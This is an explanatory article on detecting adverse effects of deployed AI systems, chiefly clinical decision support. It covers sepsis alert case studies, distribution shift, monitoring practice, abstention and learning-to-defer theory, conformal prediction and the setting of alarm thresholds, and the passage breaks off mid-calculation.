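# Detecting and responding to adverse effects of AI systems: alarms, declining to answer, and human checks

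## What can go wrong in use, and where it can be caught

Decision support software gives a person a recommendation, score or warning to help them make a decision. Hospitals use it to identify patients whose condition may be about to worsen. Other AI systems answer questions from the public or carry out tasks on someone's behalf. Developers test these systems before release, but a system can pass its tests and still contribute to harm once people depend on it. Such harm, to a person or an organisation, is called an adverse effect. It can result from the system's output, its actions, or a lack of output.

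Three safeguards cover the period after release. The first is abstention, in which the system gives no answer for a case it is unlikely to get right. If the case then goes to a person, the abstention is a referral. The second is the operator check, in which the person who uses or supervises the system (the operator) reviews an output before it takes effect. The third is outcome monitoring, in which someone compares the system's outputs with what later happened, and an alarm goes out when harm or a decline in performance appears. Most of the field evidence comes from medicine, so a hospital is the natural example.

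### From input to outcome in an emergency department

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save the patient. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presented COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis before it sets in. The University of California San Diego later used it in its emergency departments.

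Suppose a woman arrives there with a fever and a racing pulse. The input is her vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medicines, which the software collects from the hospital's records every hour. The output is a score for the risk that sepsis will begin within the next four hours. If the score passes a threshold, a nurse receives an alert, looks at the patient and decides whether to call for treatment. The action is the treatment, or the lack of it, and the outcome is what happens to the woman.

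There are three places along this line to catch an error. The first is abstention, before the score is given. If the woman's data look too unlike the cases COMPOSER can handle, the software labels her "indeterminate" and gives no prediction. Shashikumar and colleagues added this step to reduce false alarms caused by typing errors, missing values and unfamiliar patients. The second is the operator check, which is the nurse's judgement at the bedside. The third is outcome monitoring, when the hospital later compares a few months of alerts with diagnoses and deaths.

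Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value describe how good the alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that raise an alarm. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, the San Diego team set the threshold at a sensitivity of 80%, so about one in five patients who go on to develop sepsis sets off no alert. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that raise no alarm. Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that are correct. Earlier work put it at 20.1% for this threshold, even though the model already sets aside cases it does not recognise. A nurse who answers five alerts will therefore find, on average, one patient who is developing sepsis.

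The remaining measure is calibration, which is how closely the risks a system states match how often the event happens. If the system gives a hundred patients a risk of 10% each, about ten of them should have the event. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, give the example of a doctor who suggests a biopsy whenever the risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%. A model that overstates the risk will lead to many needless biopsies, even if it ranks the patients in the right order.

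### What each check misses

COMPOSER uses only the input to decide whether to abstain. A temperature mistyped as 73 degrees will look unusual, but one mistyped as 38.2 will look like an ordinary fever, and the patient will get a score. The score can also be wrong when a patient resembles earlier ones, because a new disease can produce familiar symptoms. When COMPOSER does abstain, this helps the patient only if someone then checks on her.

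The operator has evidence that the software lacks. A nurse, for example, can see the patient and knows whether the ward is full of influenza patients. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, ask clinicians to watch for predictions that conflict with their judgement, and to consider whether anything in their practice is unusual or has recently changed. But if no alert appears, there is no output to review, and the patient depends on a nurse noticing her condition unaided. People also tend to follow a system's alerts, or lack of alerts, despite contrary evidence (automation bias), and they respond less as unhelpful alarms accumulate (alarm fatigue).

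Even an attentive nurse would struggle to notice a model's slow decline, because one extra missed case in a hundred admissions looks like bad luck. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model built on intensive-care admissions from 2008 to 2010 and its performance on patients from 2017 to 2019. In the study's scenario of 100 consecutive patients, 11 of them with sepsis, the model would miss one more sepsis case and raise seven more false alarms among the later patients than among those from its own period.

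Outcome monitoring can pick up that extra miss, given enough patients, but only after some of them have come to harm. It can also mistake a success for a false alarm. If a nurse acts on a correct alert and antibiotics stop the infection before sepsis develops, the records show an alert without sepsis. The more often this happens, the less accurate the system appears. Van Calster and colleagues describe the general problem: developers build a model using data from patients whose care was not guided by it, and once staff act on its advice, no one observes what would have happened if they hadn't. A hospital that doesn't account for this when reading its accuracy figures could switch off a system that is preventing sepsis.

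### Kinds of adverse effect

The most obvious failure is a wrong answer. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* cites a commercial melanoma-detection network that researchers tested on the same skin lesions before and after they were marked with a surgical pen. Specificity differed by up to 40% depending on the marking, so ink around a harmless mole could produce a cancer warning. A dermatologist who knows about this effect can discount the warning, but a patient using the software at home probably can't.

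An operator can disregard a false warning, but a missing one gives them nothing to react to. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases in which hospital alerts mishandled the way a patient takes a drug. Some alerts appeared when they should not have, and others failed to appear. A common cause was that the alerts' lists of routes included some that do not carry a drug through the body. For instance, a rule that treats an eye drop as equivalent to a tablet may record the patient as already treated and withhold a reminder. These faults were in alert logic, not machine learning, but a machine learning model that fails to raise an alert is just as hard to notice. To find such a fault, someone has to examine cases in which no alert appeared.

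A correct answer can also do harm if the response to it is inappropriate. In April 2020 the University of Michigan paused alerts from a widely used sepsis model made by Epic Systems, a hospital record software company, after nurses reported getting too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the same model's alerts across four health systems in the three weeks before and the three weeks after the first Covid-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

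Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate, and they point out that accuracy might not have been enough. Many hospitals had designed their response to a sepsis alert for bacterial infection, and that response may not suit a patient with Covid-19. Abstention does not help when the alert is correct but the response is wrong, so the people who receive the alert have to notice the problem.

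Some harms become visible only when many cases are examined together. Obermeyer and colleagues studied a widely used model that predicted which patients needed more health care. *Bias in artificial intelligence algorithms and recommendations for mitigation* reports that the model used health care spending as a stand-in for need, which produced racial and socioeconomic bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found that remedying the disparities would increase the percentage of Black patients receiving additional care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A reviewer looking at one patient's score would have had little reason to object to it. Routine monitoring could also have missed the problem, because the model might have seemed accurate if a hospital had checked its scores against later spending.

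### Why tests before release miss so much

Most tests use past data, often from the hospitals that supplied the data for building the system. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-ray images. On a random test sample of the images, its c-statistic was 0.78, meaning it had a 78% chance of ranking a random patient with a fracture above a random patient without one. Guessing would score 0.5. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture patients with other patients of similar age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, and to 0.52 when they also matched the images on hospital details such as the scanner model and the priority of the order.

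Much of the model's apparent skill came from how the hospital had taken the images. The random split could not reveal this because the training and test images came from the same scanners. A test at another hospital might have revealed it, but Van Calster and colleagues argue that such a test only shows how a model performs in one place at one time, and that no number of these tests can establish that it is permanently valid.

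Distribution shift (or dataset shift) is the general name for a difference between the cases a system is used on and those its developers built and tested it on. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* lists these kinds: covariate shift, a change in how often different inputs *x* occur, P(*x*); label shift, a change in how often the outcome *y* occurs overall, P(*y*); and concept drift, a change in the chance of the outcome for a patient with given inputs, P(*y*|*x*).

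A change of software can alter a model's inputs. In their supplement, Finlayson and colleagues cite a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its performance dropped suddenly when the hospital switched its data system from CareVue to MetaVision. The patients were no different, but the new software recorded even identical measurements slightly differently. Adapting the data format let the model work with both systems.

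Van Calster and colleagues use kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals as an example of a change in how often an outcome occurs. Researchers built several models on data from patients in 2003 and followed their performance up to 2012, while the share of patients who suffered the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The models increasingly overstated the risk, but a hospital that tracked only how well they ranked patients would have missed the problem, because they ranked patients about as well as before, with a c-statistic near 0.75.

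In heart surgery, the relation between patients' characteristics and their risk of death changed. Researchers compared predictions from EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after an operation, with the results of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted mortality was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, predicted mortality had risen to 7.6% while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. Patients were recorded as older and sicker, which raised their scores, and better care had probably lowered the risk of death for patients with the same score.

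As that case suggests, the forms of shift rarely occur separately. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* proposes dropping the usual assumption that the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed when the inputs change, because an unmeasured factor can affect both the inputs and that relation. The distinction still matters for detection because software can flag unfamiliar inputs on the day they arrive, but if the relation changes while the patients look the same, only their outcomes will show it.

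It is also not always clear afterwards which shift took place, or whether one did. Nurses were the first to raise the surge in sepsis alerts at Michigan. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that shut the alerts off, attribute the surge to a changed relation between fever and bacterial sepsis. Wong and colleagues allow for that, but suggest it may instead have happened because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery. The remaining patients were sicker, so even a sound model would have flagged more of them. Without accuracy figures, the question stays open.

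Hospitals can reduce the risk by running a new system in shadow mode, on live cases but with its outputs hidden from clinicians. Finlayson and colleagues recommend this for each new clinical setting. Shadow mode can expose a mismatch with local patients or equipment, but it cannot show how staff will respond to alerts, because they do not see any.

### The state of monitoring: NIST AI 800-4

Monitoring after release therefore has to cover a lot, and its methods are still new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest recent survey. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started from 23 papers and a draft list of categories. In April and May 2025 it held three online workshops: one for federal staff, one for invited outside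 experts, and a larger one with 157 attendees from across industry and research. The literature review grew to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The survey focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

They divide monitoring into six categories. The right-hand column applies each to the sepsis alert.

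| Category | NIST's question | In the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Do the scores still match who develops sepsis? |
| Operational | Does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Do the hourly data arrive? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to humans and high quality? | Do nurses understand the alerts and act on them sensibly? |
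| Security | Is it secure against attacks and misuse? | Could someone tamper with the data or the model? |
| Compliance | Does it adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the hospital's use follow the rules that apply? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Do some groups of patients fare worse than others? |

Rao and colleagues conclude that best practices, validated methods and common terms are still "nascent". They base this on what practitioners and researchers report, not on a trial of any monitoring method, and the workshop quotations come from notes because nobody recorded the sessions. Even "AI incident" has no clear definition, and each incident database applies its own criteria. Attendees asked how to tell when a model has gone stale, and how far its performance may move from its starting level before someone steps in. One doubted that pop-up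 surveys would help, because users ignore them or answer only when they are unhappy.

The hardest gap to fill is information about outcomes. Rao and colleagues quote Dolin and co-authors as saying that the true answers needed to check a system in use are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also cite Paeth and co-authors on harm that is spread over thousands of people and may be impossible to observe in any one of them. Incident reports are poorly suited to detecting such harm because they begin with somebody noticing that something went wrong.

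## Theory: when a system should decline to answer

A system must decide whether to answer before anyone knows whether its answer would be right. It can only estimate the chance of an error, and someone has to weigh that chance against the burden of asking a person. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, solved this problem for machines that read printed characters. When worn type or electrical noise made a character hard to identify, a machine could reject it instead of guessing. Chow assigned a loss to each error, rejection and correct reading, and derived the rule with the lowest expected loss.

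### Chow's rule

Let *p* be the probability that the system's best answer is right. A wrong answer costs *E*, a referral costs *R*, and a right answer costs nothing. If the system answers, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *E*. If it refers the case, the cost is *R*. It should therefore answer only when

(1 − *p*) × *E* < *R*, which is the same as *p* > 1 − *R*/*E*.

Highleyman (1962), who credits Chow with the general solution, describes this simple version and requires an error to be worse than a rejection. Otherwise, there would be no reason to refer anything.

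Suppose software reads X-rays for fractures and can refer them to a radiologist. A wrong reading is a loss of 100 units, the radiologist's time for a review is a loss of 4, and the radiologist gets 6% of cases wrong. The expected loss from a referral is then 4 + 0.06 × 100 = 10, so the software should answer only when its reading is at least 90% likely to be correct. The expected loss from answering is 5 when the reading is 95% likely to be correct and 20 when it is 80% likely.

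For a yes-or-no question like this one, the rule divides the probability of a fracture into three ranges. The software reports a fracture above 90%, reports none below 10%, and refers everything in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the software needs only the range, not the exact probability. For example, an X-ray with a 93% chance of showing a fracture gets the same report as one with a 99% chance.

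The example gives both kinds of error the same penalty, but missing a fracture is usually worse than reporting one that isn't there. The software can instead choose whichever of the three options has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty is 100 for a missed fracture, 20 for a false report and still 10 for a referral, the software should report no fracture when the probability of one is below 10%, report a fracture when it is above 50%, and refer the cases in between.

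The radiologist's 6% error rate might be an average over all X-rays, but the radiologist will only see the referred ones, which tend to be harder. If the radiologist gets 26% of those wrong, a referral costs 4 + 0.26 × 100 = 30 and the threshold falls to 70%. The software should now answer when it is 80% sure, because the expected cost of answering is 20, less than the 30 for a referral. With the lower threshold, the X-rays it still refers may be even harder, so the 26% may be too low.

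### Learning to defer

A single error rate for all referred cases also ignores that people are better at some cases than others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that is bad at detecting melanomas without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would refer these cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. If the doctor diagnoses another illness well, the model should refer those cases even when its confidence is fairly high.

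Madras and colleagues propose an alternative called learning to defer, in which the system learns when to hand a case to a person by considering how well that person is likely to do on it. They prove that ordinary rejection is a special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best possible rule when only errors matter: refer a case if the person is at least as likely to be right as the system. The X-ray example also has a review cost of 4. If the radiologist has a probability *q* of being right, referral costs 4 + 100 × (1 − *q*), and the software should answer when

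*p* > *q* − 0.04.

This gives the earlier thresholds of 90% when *q* is 94% and 70% when *q* is 74%, but *q* can now vary from one X-ray to the next. Take a wrist that the software has an 85% chance of reading correctly and the radiologist a 97% chance. The expected loss is 15 for answering and 7 for referring, so the software should refer it. For a rib where the software's chance is 75% and the radiologist's is 70%, the expected loss is 25 for answering and 34 for referring, so the software should answer. The software would refer both X-rays under a fixed threshold of 90% and neither under one of 70%.

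One way to build a system that refers some cases to an expert is to train a classifier, train a second model to predict when the expert will be right, and compare the two. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail if the classifier is too simple to handle every case. In their example, there are two groups of cases, and the expert is always right about the larger one. A simple classifier trained on all the cases may fit neither group, because it has to compromise between them. If it is trained together with the referral rule, the system can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the classifier to the smaller one.

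Mozannar and Sontag's method adds one more output, "defer", to an ordinary neural network. For each past case, training raises the score for the correct answer, and it also raises the score for deferring, but only if the expert was right about that case. They prove that the ideal solution to this training problem is also the ideal rule for when to defer. A real network may fall short of this ideal because it learns from limited data.

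The method needs records of what the expert decided on many cases, including cases the system would normally answer itself. Such records are scarce, so Madras and colleagues tested their approach on partly synthetic data. They simulated people who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found that deferring to them could make the combined decisions of model and person more accurate or fairer. They also argue that if a doctor is biased against a group, a less biased model should refer that group's cases to the doctor less often.

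These results do not show how a radiologist would perform on a day made up entirely of difficult referrals. A hospital also has more than one radiologist, and its staff change. Later methods choose among several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews and extends them. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses experts who vary.

### Error against coverage

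All of these rules require someone to assign a number to how bad an error is. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubt that such numbers can always be assigned, and give the example of deciding how bad it is to disengage a car's autopilot. They prefer to set an acceptable error rate and then find how many cases the system can answer without exceeding it.

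This approach, called selective classification, uses two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases that the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. If a system answers 800 of 1,000 cases and gets 16 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 16/800, or 2%. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every confidence threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. A hospital can set a maximum error rate and seek the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest error rate. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls these the bounded-improvement and bounded-abstention models. Chow considered the bounded-abstention model in 1957, as an alternative to assigning penalties.

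In a later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow showed that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate. Suppose raising the threshold from 90% to 91% makes the software refer another 50 of every 1,000 X-rays. Each of these had a 9% to 10% chance of error, so the change prevents about five errors. Adding up the errors prevented at each such step gives the total number of errors without anyone checking an answer, provided the probabilities are correct.

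The curve runs from a system that answers every case to one that makes no errors. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) asked how many cases a system can answer without making any errors. They assume that one of the candidate rules the system can learn is perfect. The system keeps every candidate that fits its training data and answers only when all of them agree. The perfect rule is always among those kept, so a unanimous answer can't be wrong.

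El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that with a finite number of candidate rules, the share of cases the system has to refer shrinks towards zero as the training data grow. This guarantee may not hold with an infinite number. Even for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, they construct a situation in which a system that must never err has to refer every case. Medicine is harder still, because no perfect rule exists when two patients with identical records can have different outcomes.

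### A guaranteed error rate

A system that makes few errors on a test sample may just have been lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv allow for this with a method that takes a trained network, a maximum error rate and a set of labelled cases that the network has not seen. The user also chooses how much risk to accept that the true error rate will exceed the maximum. In their experiments this was 0.1%. The method works as follows:

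1. Sort the labelled cases by the network's confidence.
2. Choose a threshold, and count the errors among the cases at or above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. This is the rate at which so few errors would have only a 0.1% chance of occurring, with that 0.1% divided among all the thresholds the search will try.
4. If the limit is below the maximum, try a lower threshold so that the system answers more cases. If not, try a higher one. Repeat, halving the range each time.

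The third step requires a large sample. If a system tries a single threshold and makes no errors on *n* answered cases, the limit *b* satisfies (1 − *b*)^*n* = 0.001. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1%, the system would need to answer 688 cases without an error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their network had an error rate of about 6.5% when it answered everything. They used about 5,000 images to choose the thresholds and another 5,000 to test them.

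| Maximum error rate | Images answered in the test | Error rate on those images |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% |

Coverage falls faster as the limit on errors gets stricter. Lowering the maximum error rate from 6% to 5% reduces coverage by about two percentage points, while lowering it from 2% to 1% reduces it by six. The network also refers many images that it would have classified correctly. At the 1% setting, it refers about 214 of every 1,000 images but would have misclassified fewer than 60 of them. If each review is expensive, a hospital may prefer to accept a few more errors.

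The guarantee does not depend on a good measure of confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked answers by the network's highest score for any possible answer, but the method works with any ranking. A bad ranking places errors among the most confident answers, so the system may have to refer most cases or may not reach the target at all. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) notes that much of the research on abstention assumes a useful confidence score already exists. Experiments are needed to determine whether current AI systems can provide one.

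### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one. The user chooses a permitted error rate, such as 10%, and the method produces sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe how to do this with any trained model. They call the share of sets that contain the right answer "coverage", which is different from the share of cases a system answers.

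Suppose a system examines skin lesions and assigns a probability to each of three diagnoses: a harmless mole and two skin cancers, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma. A hospital has 99 calibration cases, which are lesions with confirmed diagnoses that were not used to train the system.

1. For each calibration case, subtract from 1 the probability that the system gave to the true diagnosis. This is the case's score, and a high score means that the system was badly wrong.
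2. Sort the 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 99 + 1 by 0.9, which gives 90, and take the 90th smallest score as the cutoff. Suppose it is 0.65.
4. For a new lesion, work out the score that each diagnosis would have if it were the true one. Keep every diagnosis that scores 0.65 or less, which means every diagnosis with a probability of at least 35%.
5. If exactly one diagnosis is left, give it as the answer. Otherwise refer the patient.

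If the system gives a lesion an 80% chance of being a mole, 15% melanoma and 5% carcinoma, only "mole" reaches the 35% threshold, so the system answers. If the probabilities are 50%, 42% and 8%, both "mole" and "melanoma" reach the threshold, so a dermatologist has to decide. If they are 34%, 33% and 33%, no diagnosis reaches it, and the patient also goes to the dermatologist.

The guarantee comes from an argument about ranks. If the new lesion comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. Ignoring ties, the score has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis. In general, for *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate α, the set contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α and at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

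None of this requires the system's probabilities to be accurate. Angelopoulos and Bates describe an extreme case in which the scores are random noise. The sets still contain the right answer often enough, but only because they include a large random selection of the possible answers, so in a clinic such a system would refer almost every patient.

The 90% also applies to the sets, not to the answers the system gives after referring some patients. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 100 will have sets that lack the true diagnosis. If the system answers 600 cases and all 100 failures are among them, one in six of its answers will be wrong. A hospital that wants to limit the error rate among answered cases should set that limit directly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv do.

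### Why the guarantee is only an average

The guarantee is an average over patients, so it can hold even when some groups do much worse than others. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have light skin and 100 have dark skin, and the sets contain the true diagnosis for 94% of the first group and 54% of the second. The sets are then correct for 846 + 54 = 900 patients, or 90% overall. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) raises this concern about subgroups and examines whether a method could give every patient the same guarantee without assumptions about the data.

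When patients differ on continuous measurements such as blood pressure, no useful method can give a guarantee for each patient unless it assumes that similar patients have similar outcomes. No calibration case exactly matches the next patient, so without that assumption the method's predictions would be too vague. For a numerical prediction, the paper cites proofs that a method with a guarantee for each patient would have to give ranges of infinite average length. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) reports that the difficulty persists even for weaker versions of this guarantee.

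A guarantee for each group is easier to obtain. The hospital can calculate a separate cutoff for each group, a method that Angelopoulos and Bates call group-balanced conformal prediction. The hospital has to choose the groups in advance and have enough calibration cases in each. For a permitted error rate of 10%, a group needs at least nine cases. With eight, the cutoff would be the ninth smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the only safe set contains every diagnosis.

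Another option is to change the score. Angelopoulos and Bates warn that the simple score in the skin example tends to fall short of the target on hard groups and exceed it on easy ones. Adaptive prediction sets are meant to correct this by adding diagnoses, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability reaches a cutoff, which also comes from the calibration cases. This makes the sets larger for difficult patients, but it doesn't guarantee the result for any one of them.

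The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 99 calibration cases the hospital might have drawn. With one particular set, the true figure typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method is stricter, because its limit fails for at most 0.1% of the samples a user might draw. But the limit still applies to the average over patients, and some groups may have an error rate well above it.

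### When the confidence is wrong

Poor calibration harms Chow's rule most directly, because the rule compares the stated probability with a fixed threshold. If the X-ray software is 92% confident about a group of X-rays but reads only 80% of them correctly, it will answer them at an average cost of 20, when a referral would have cost 10. If it is 85% confident but right 95% of the time, it will refer X-rays it should have answered and waste the radiologist's time. An error in the probability does harm only if it moves a case across the threshold.

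*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class, which gave better results on remote-sensing images. More recently, *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) noted that probabilities are especially hard to estimate with deep neural networks. Learning to defer has an additional weakness because it also depends on an estimate of the person's accuracy, which may be based on only a few past cases.

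In selective classification, the order of the cases matters more than the probabilities. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested temperature scaling, a common correction that divides a network's raw scores by a constant to make it more or less confident overall. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, this greatly improved calibration but did not close the gap between the network's performance and the best possible ordering, because a single constant does little to move a wrong answer below a right one. A hospital system recalibrated this way could therefore refer nearly the same patients as before. Deep ensembles, which combine several networks, did improve the order.

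Some systems give a risk instead of an answer, which makes it harder to tell whether a single prediction was wrong. If a model gives a patient a 10% risk of sepsis and she develops it, the model has not necessarily made a mistake. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (2022) therefore judges abstention by how closely predicted risks match observed rates (calibration) among the cases that the system answers. The system need not decline to answer when it predicts a 50% risk if that figure is reliable.

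### When the cases change

Distribution shift is a more serious problem, because both Geifman and El-Yaniv's limit and the conformal guarantee assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. Suppose the skin clinic buys a new camera, and the true diagnosis now scores 0.65 or less for only 70% of patients. The sets will then leave out the true diagnosis for the other 30%. The system may still give a single diagnosis as often as before, so its output may not reveal the change.

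*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* tested this on simple artificial data and on Camelyon17, a set of cancer-detection images whose test images come from a different hospital. As the shift grew, selective classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis covering the same experiments, also reports tests on photographs with five levels of artificial corruption. The stronger the corruption, the further performance fell below what a perfect ordering would have achieved, meaning that abstention no longer separated the easy cases from the hard ones.

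The evidence in a case can also become less complete. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave Google's Gemini model a third of the usual number of frames from each video, and the model's confidence fell only modestly. The model still made fewer errors on the questions where it was more confident, so a test of that ranking alone would not have revealed that its confidence had fallen too little. A hospital system missing most of a patient's laboratory results could behave the same way.

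*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons to abstain. In ambiguity rejection, the system has seen similar cases but cannot tell the possible answers apart. In novelty rejection, the case is too different from anything in the training data. A network can give a high probability to an unfamiliar case, so a threshold on confidence may let it through. A separate filter for unfamiliar inputs, like the one in COMPOSER, can catch the case first. But this kind of filter ignores the model's output and so generally can't detect ambiguity, which means a system may need both checks.

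Some recent methods combine a model's raw scores with a case's distance from the training data. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* describes one that made abstention more robust when the inputs changed. It also describes new confidence scores, introduced by Liang and co-authors in 2024, that improved reliability on shifted data. *ShiftGuard* (2026) adds a simple distance score to a method with a guaranteed error rate. Its tests were small and used images from the same distribution as the training data, so they cannot show whether the distance score helps under shift.

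Angelopoulos and Bates cover two versions of conformal prediction for changing data. The first is for when only the mix of patients has changed, and it gives more weight to the calibration cases that resemble the hospital's current patients. It requires a good estimate of how the mix has changed, and it cannot correct for concept drift like that in heart surgery. The second gives more weight to recent cases, so the hospital needs a steady supply of recent outcomes. Those may arrive within days for a suspected fracture, but a cancer missed by screening may take years to appear.

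## Theory: false alarms and the detection of decline

An alarm alerts a person to a reading that could be wrong, a patient who could be getting worse, or a rise in the system's own error rate. Some alarms will be false, and how many depends on the quality of the alarm and how rare the problem is.

### Why most alarms about rare errors are false

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A second program checks every output and raises an alarm when an error seems likely. Its sensitivity is 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100 wrong outputs. Its specificity is 95%, so it also flags 5% of the 9,900 correct ones, or 495. Of the 585 alarms, 90 are for actual errors, so the positive predictive value is about 15%.

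In general, if *w* is the share of outputs that are wrong, the positive predictive value is

(sensitivity × *w*) / (sensitivity × *w* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *w*)).

If 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs were wrong, the same checker would give 900 true alarms and 450 false ones, so two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. If only ten were wrong, it would give nine true alarms and about 500 false ones, so fewer than 2% would be correct. When a hospital improves its main system, the checker's alarms therefore become less reliable, even though the checker hasn't changed. For the same reason, a positive predictive value measured at one hospital may not hold at another.

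Better specificity would raise the positive predictive value more than better sensitivity would. Catching all 100 errors would raise it only from 15% to 17%. To make half the alarms correct while still catching 90 errors, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 495 to 90, which requires a specificity of 99.1%.

### Where to set the threshold

A checker usually gives each output a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the alarm goes off. In signal detection theory, the study of how to tell a signal from noise, this choice is a trade-off between misses and false alarms. A lower threshold catches more wrong outputs but produces more false alarms.

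As with Chow's rule, the best threshold follows from the costs. Let *M* be the cost of missing a wrong output, *F* the cost of a false alarm, and *p* the probability that an output with a given score is wrong. Silence costs *p* × *M* on average, and an alarm costs (1 − *p*) × *F*. The alarm should go off when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

If a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should go off whenever the probability of an error is above 1/59, or 1.7%.

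The frequency of errors affects *p*. Let *L* be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common a score is among wrong outputs than among correct ones. The odds that an output is wrong are then *L* × *w*/(1 − *w*), and the rule becomes

*L* > (1 − *w*)/*w* × *F*/*M*.

The ratio (1 − *w*)/*w* is 99 when one output in 100 is wrong and 999 when one in 1,000 is wrong, so in the second case a score has to provide evidence about ten times as strong before an alarm is worthwhile.

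The table shows the effect on the checker if the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width. At a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the centres of the curves are 2.9 standard deviations apart.

| Wrong outputs per 10,000 | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Sensitivity at the best threshold | False alarms per 10,000 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
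| 100 | 58 | 90% | 495 | 15% |
| 100 | 10 | 75% | 122 | 38% |
| 10 | 58 | 69% | 74 | 8% |

An alarm that is wrong 85% of the time can therefore be the best one available if a miss is 58 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is only ten times as bad, the hospital should accept 25 missed errors instead of ten, which will leave it with about a quarter as many false alarms. When errors become rarer but misses and false alarms do the same harm as before, the threshold should rise, so the checker will catch a smaller share of the errors, as the last row shows.

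The hardest part of applying the rule is deciding how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alarm. The rule also treats every false alarm as equally harmful, although a nurse's twentieth of the day may make her slower to answer the next one. A hospital can avoid stating these harms by fixing the sensitivity, as the San Diego team did with COMPOSER, but any threshold it chooses still implies a ratio between them.

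### How long a decline takes to show

To find out whether a whole system has got worse, a hospital has to compare error rates. Suppose the rate was 5% at release and the hospital wants to know if it has risen to 8%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the test's power). It looks only for an increase, which makes the test one-sided. The number of cases it needs is

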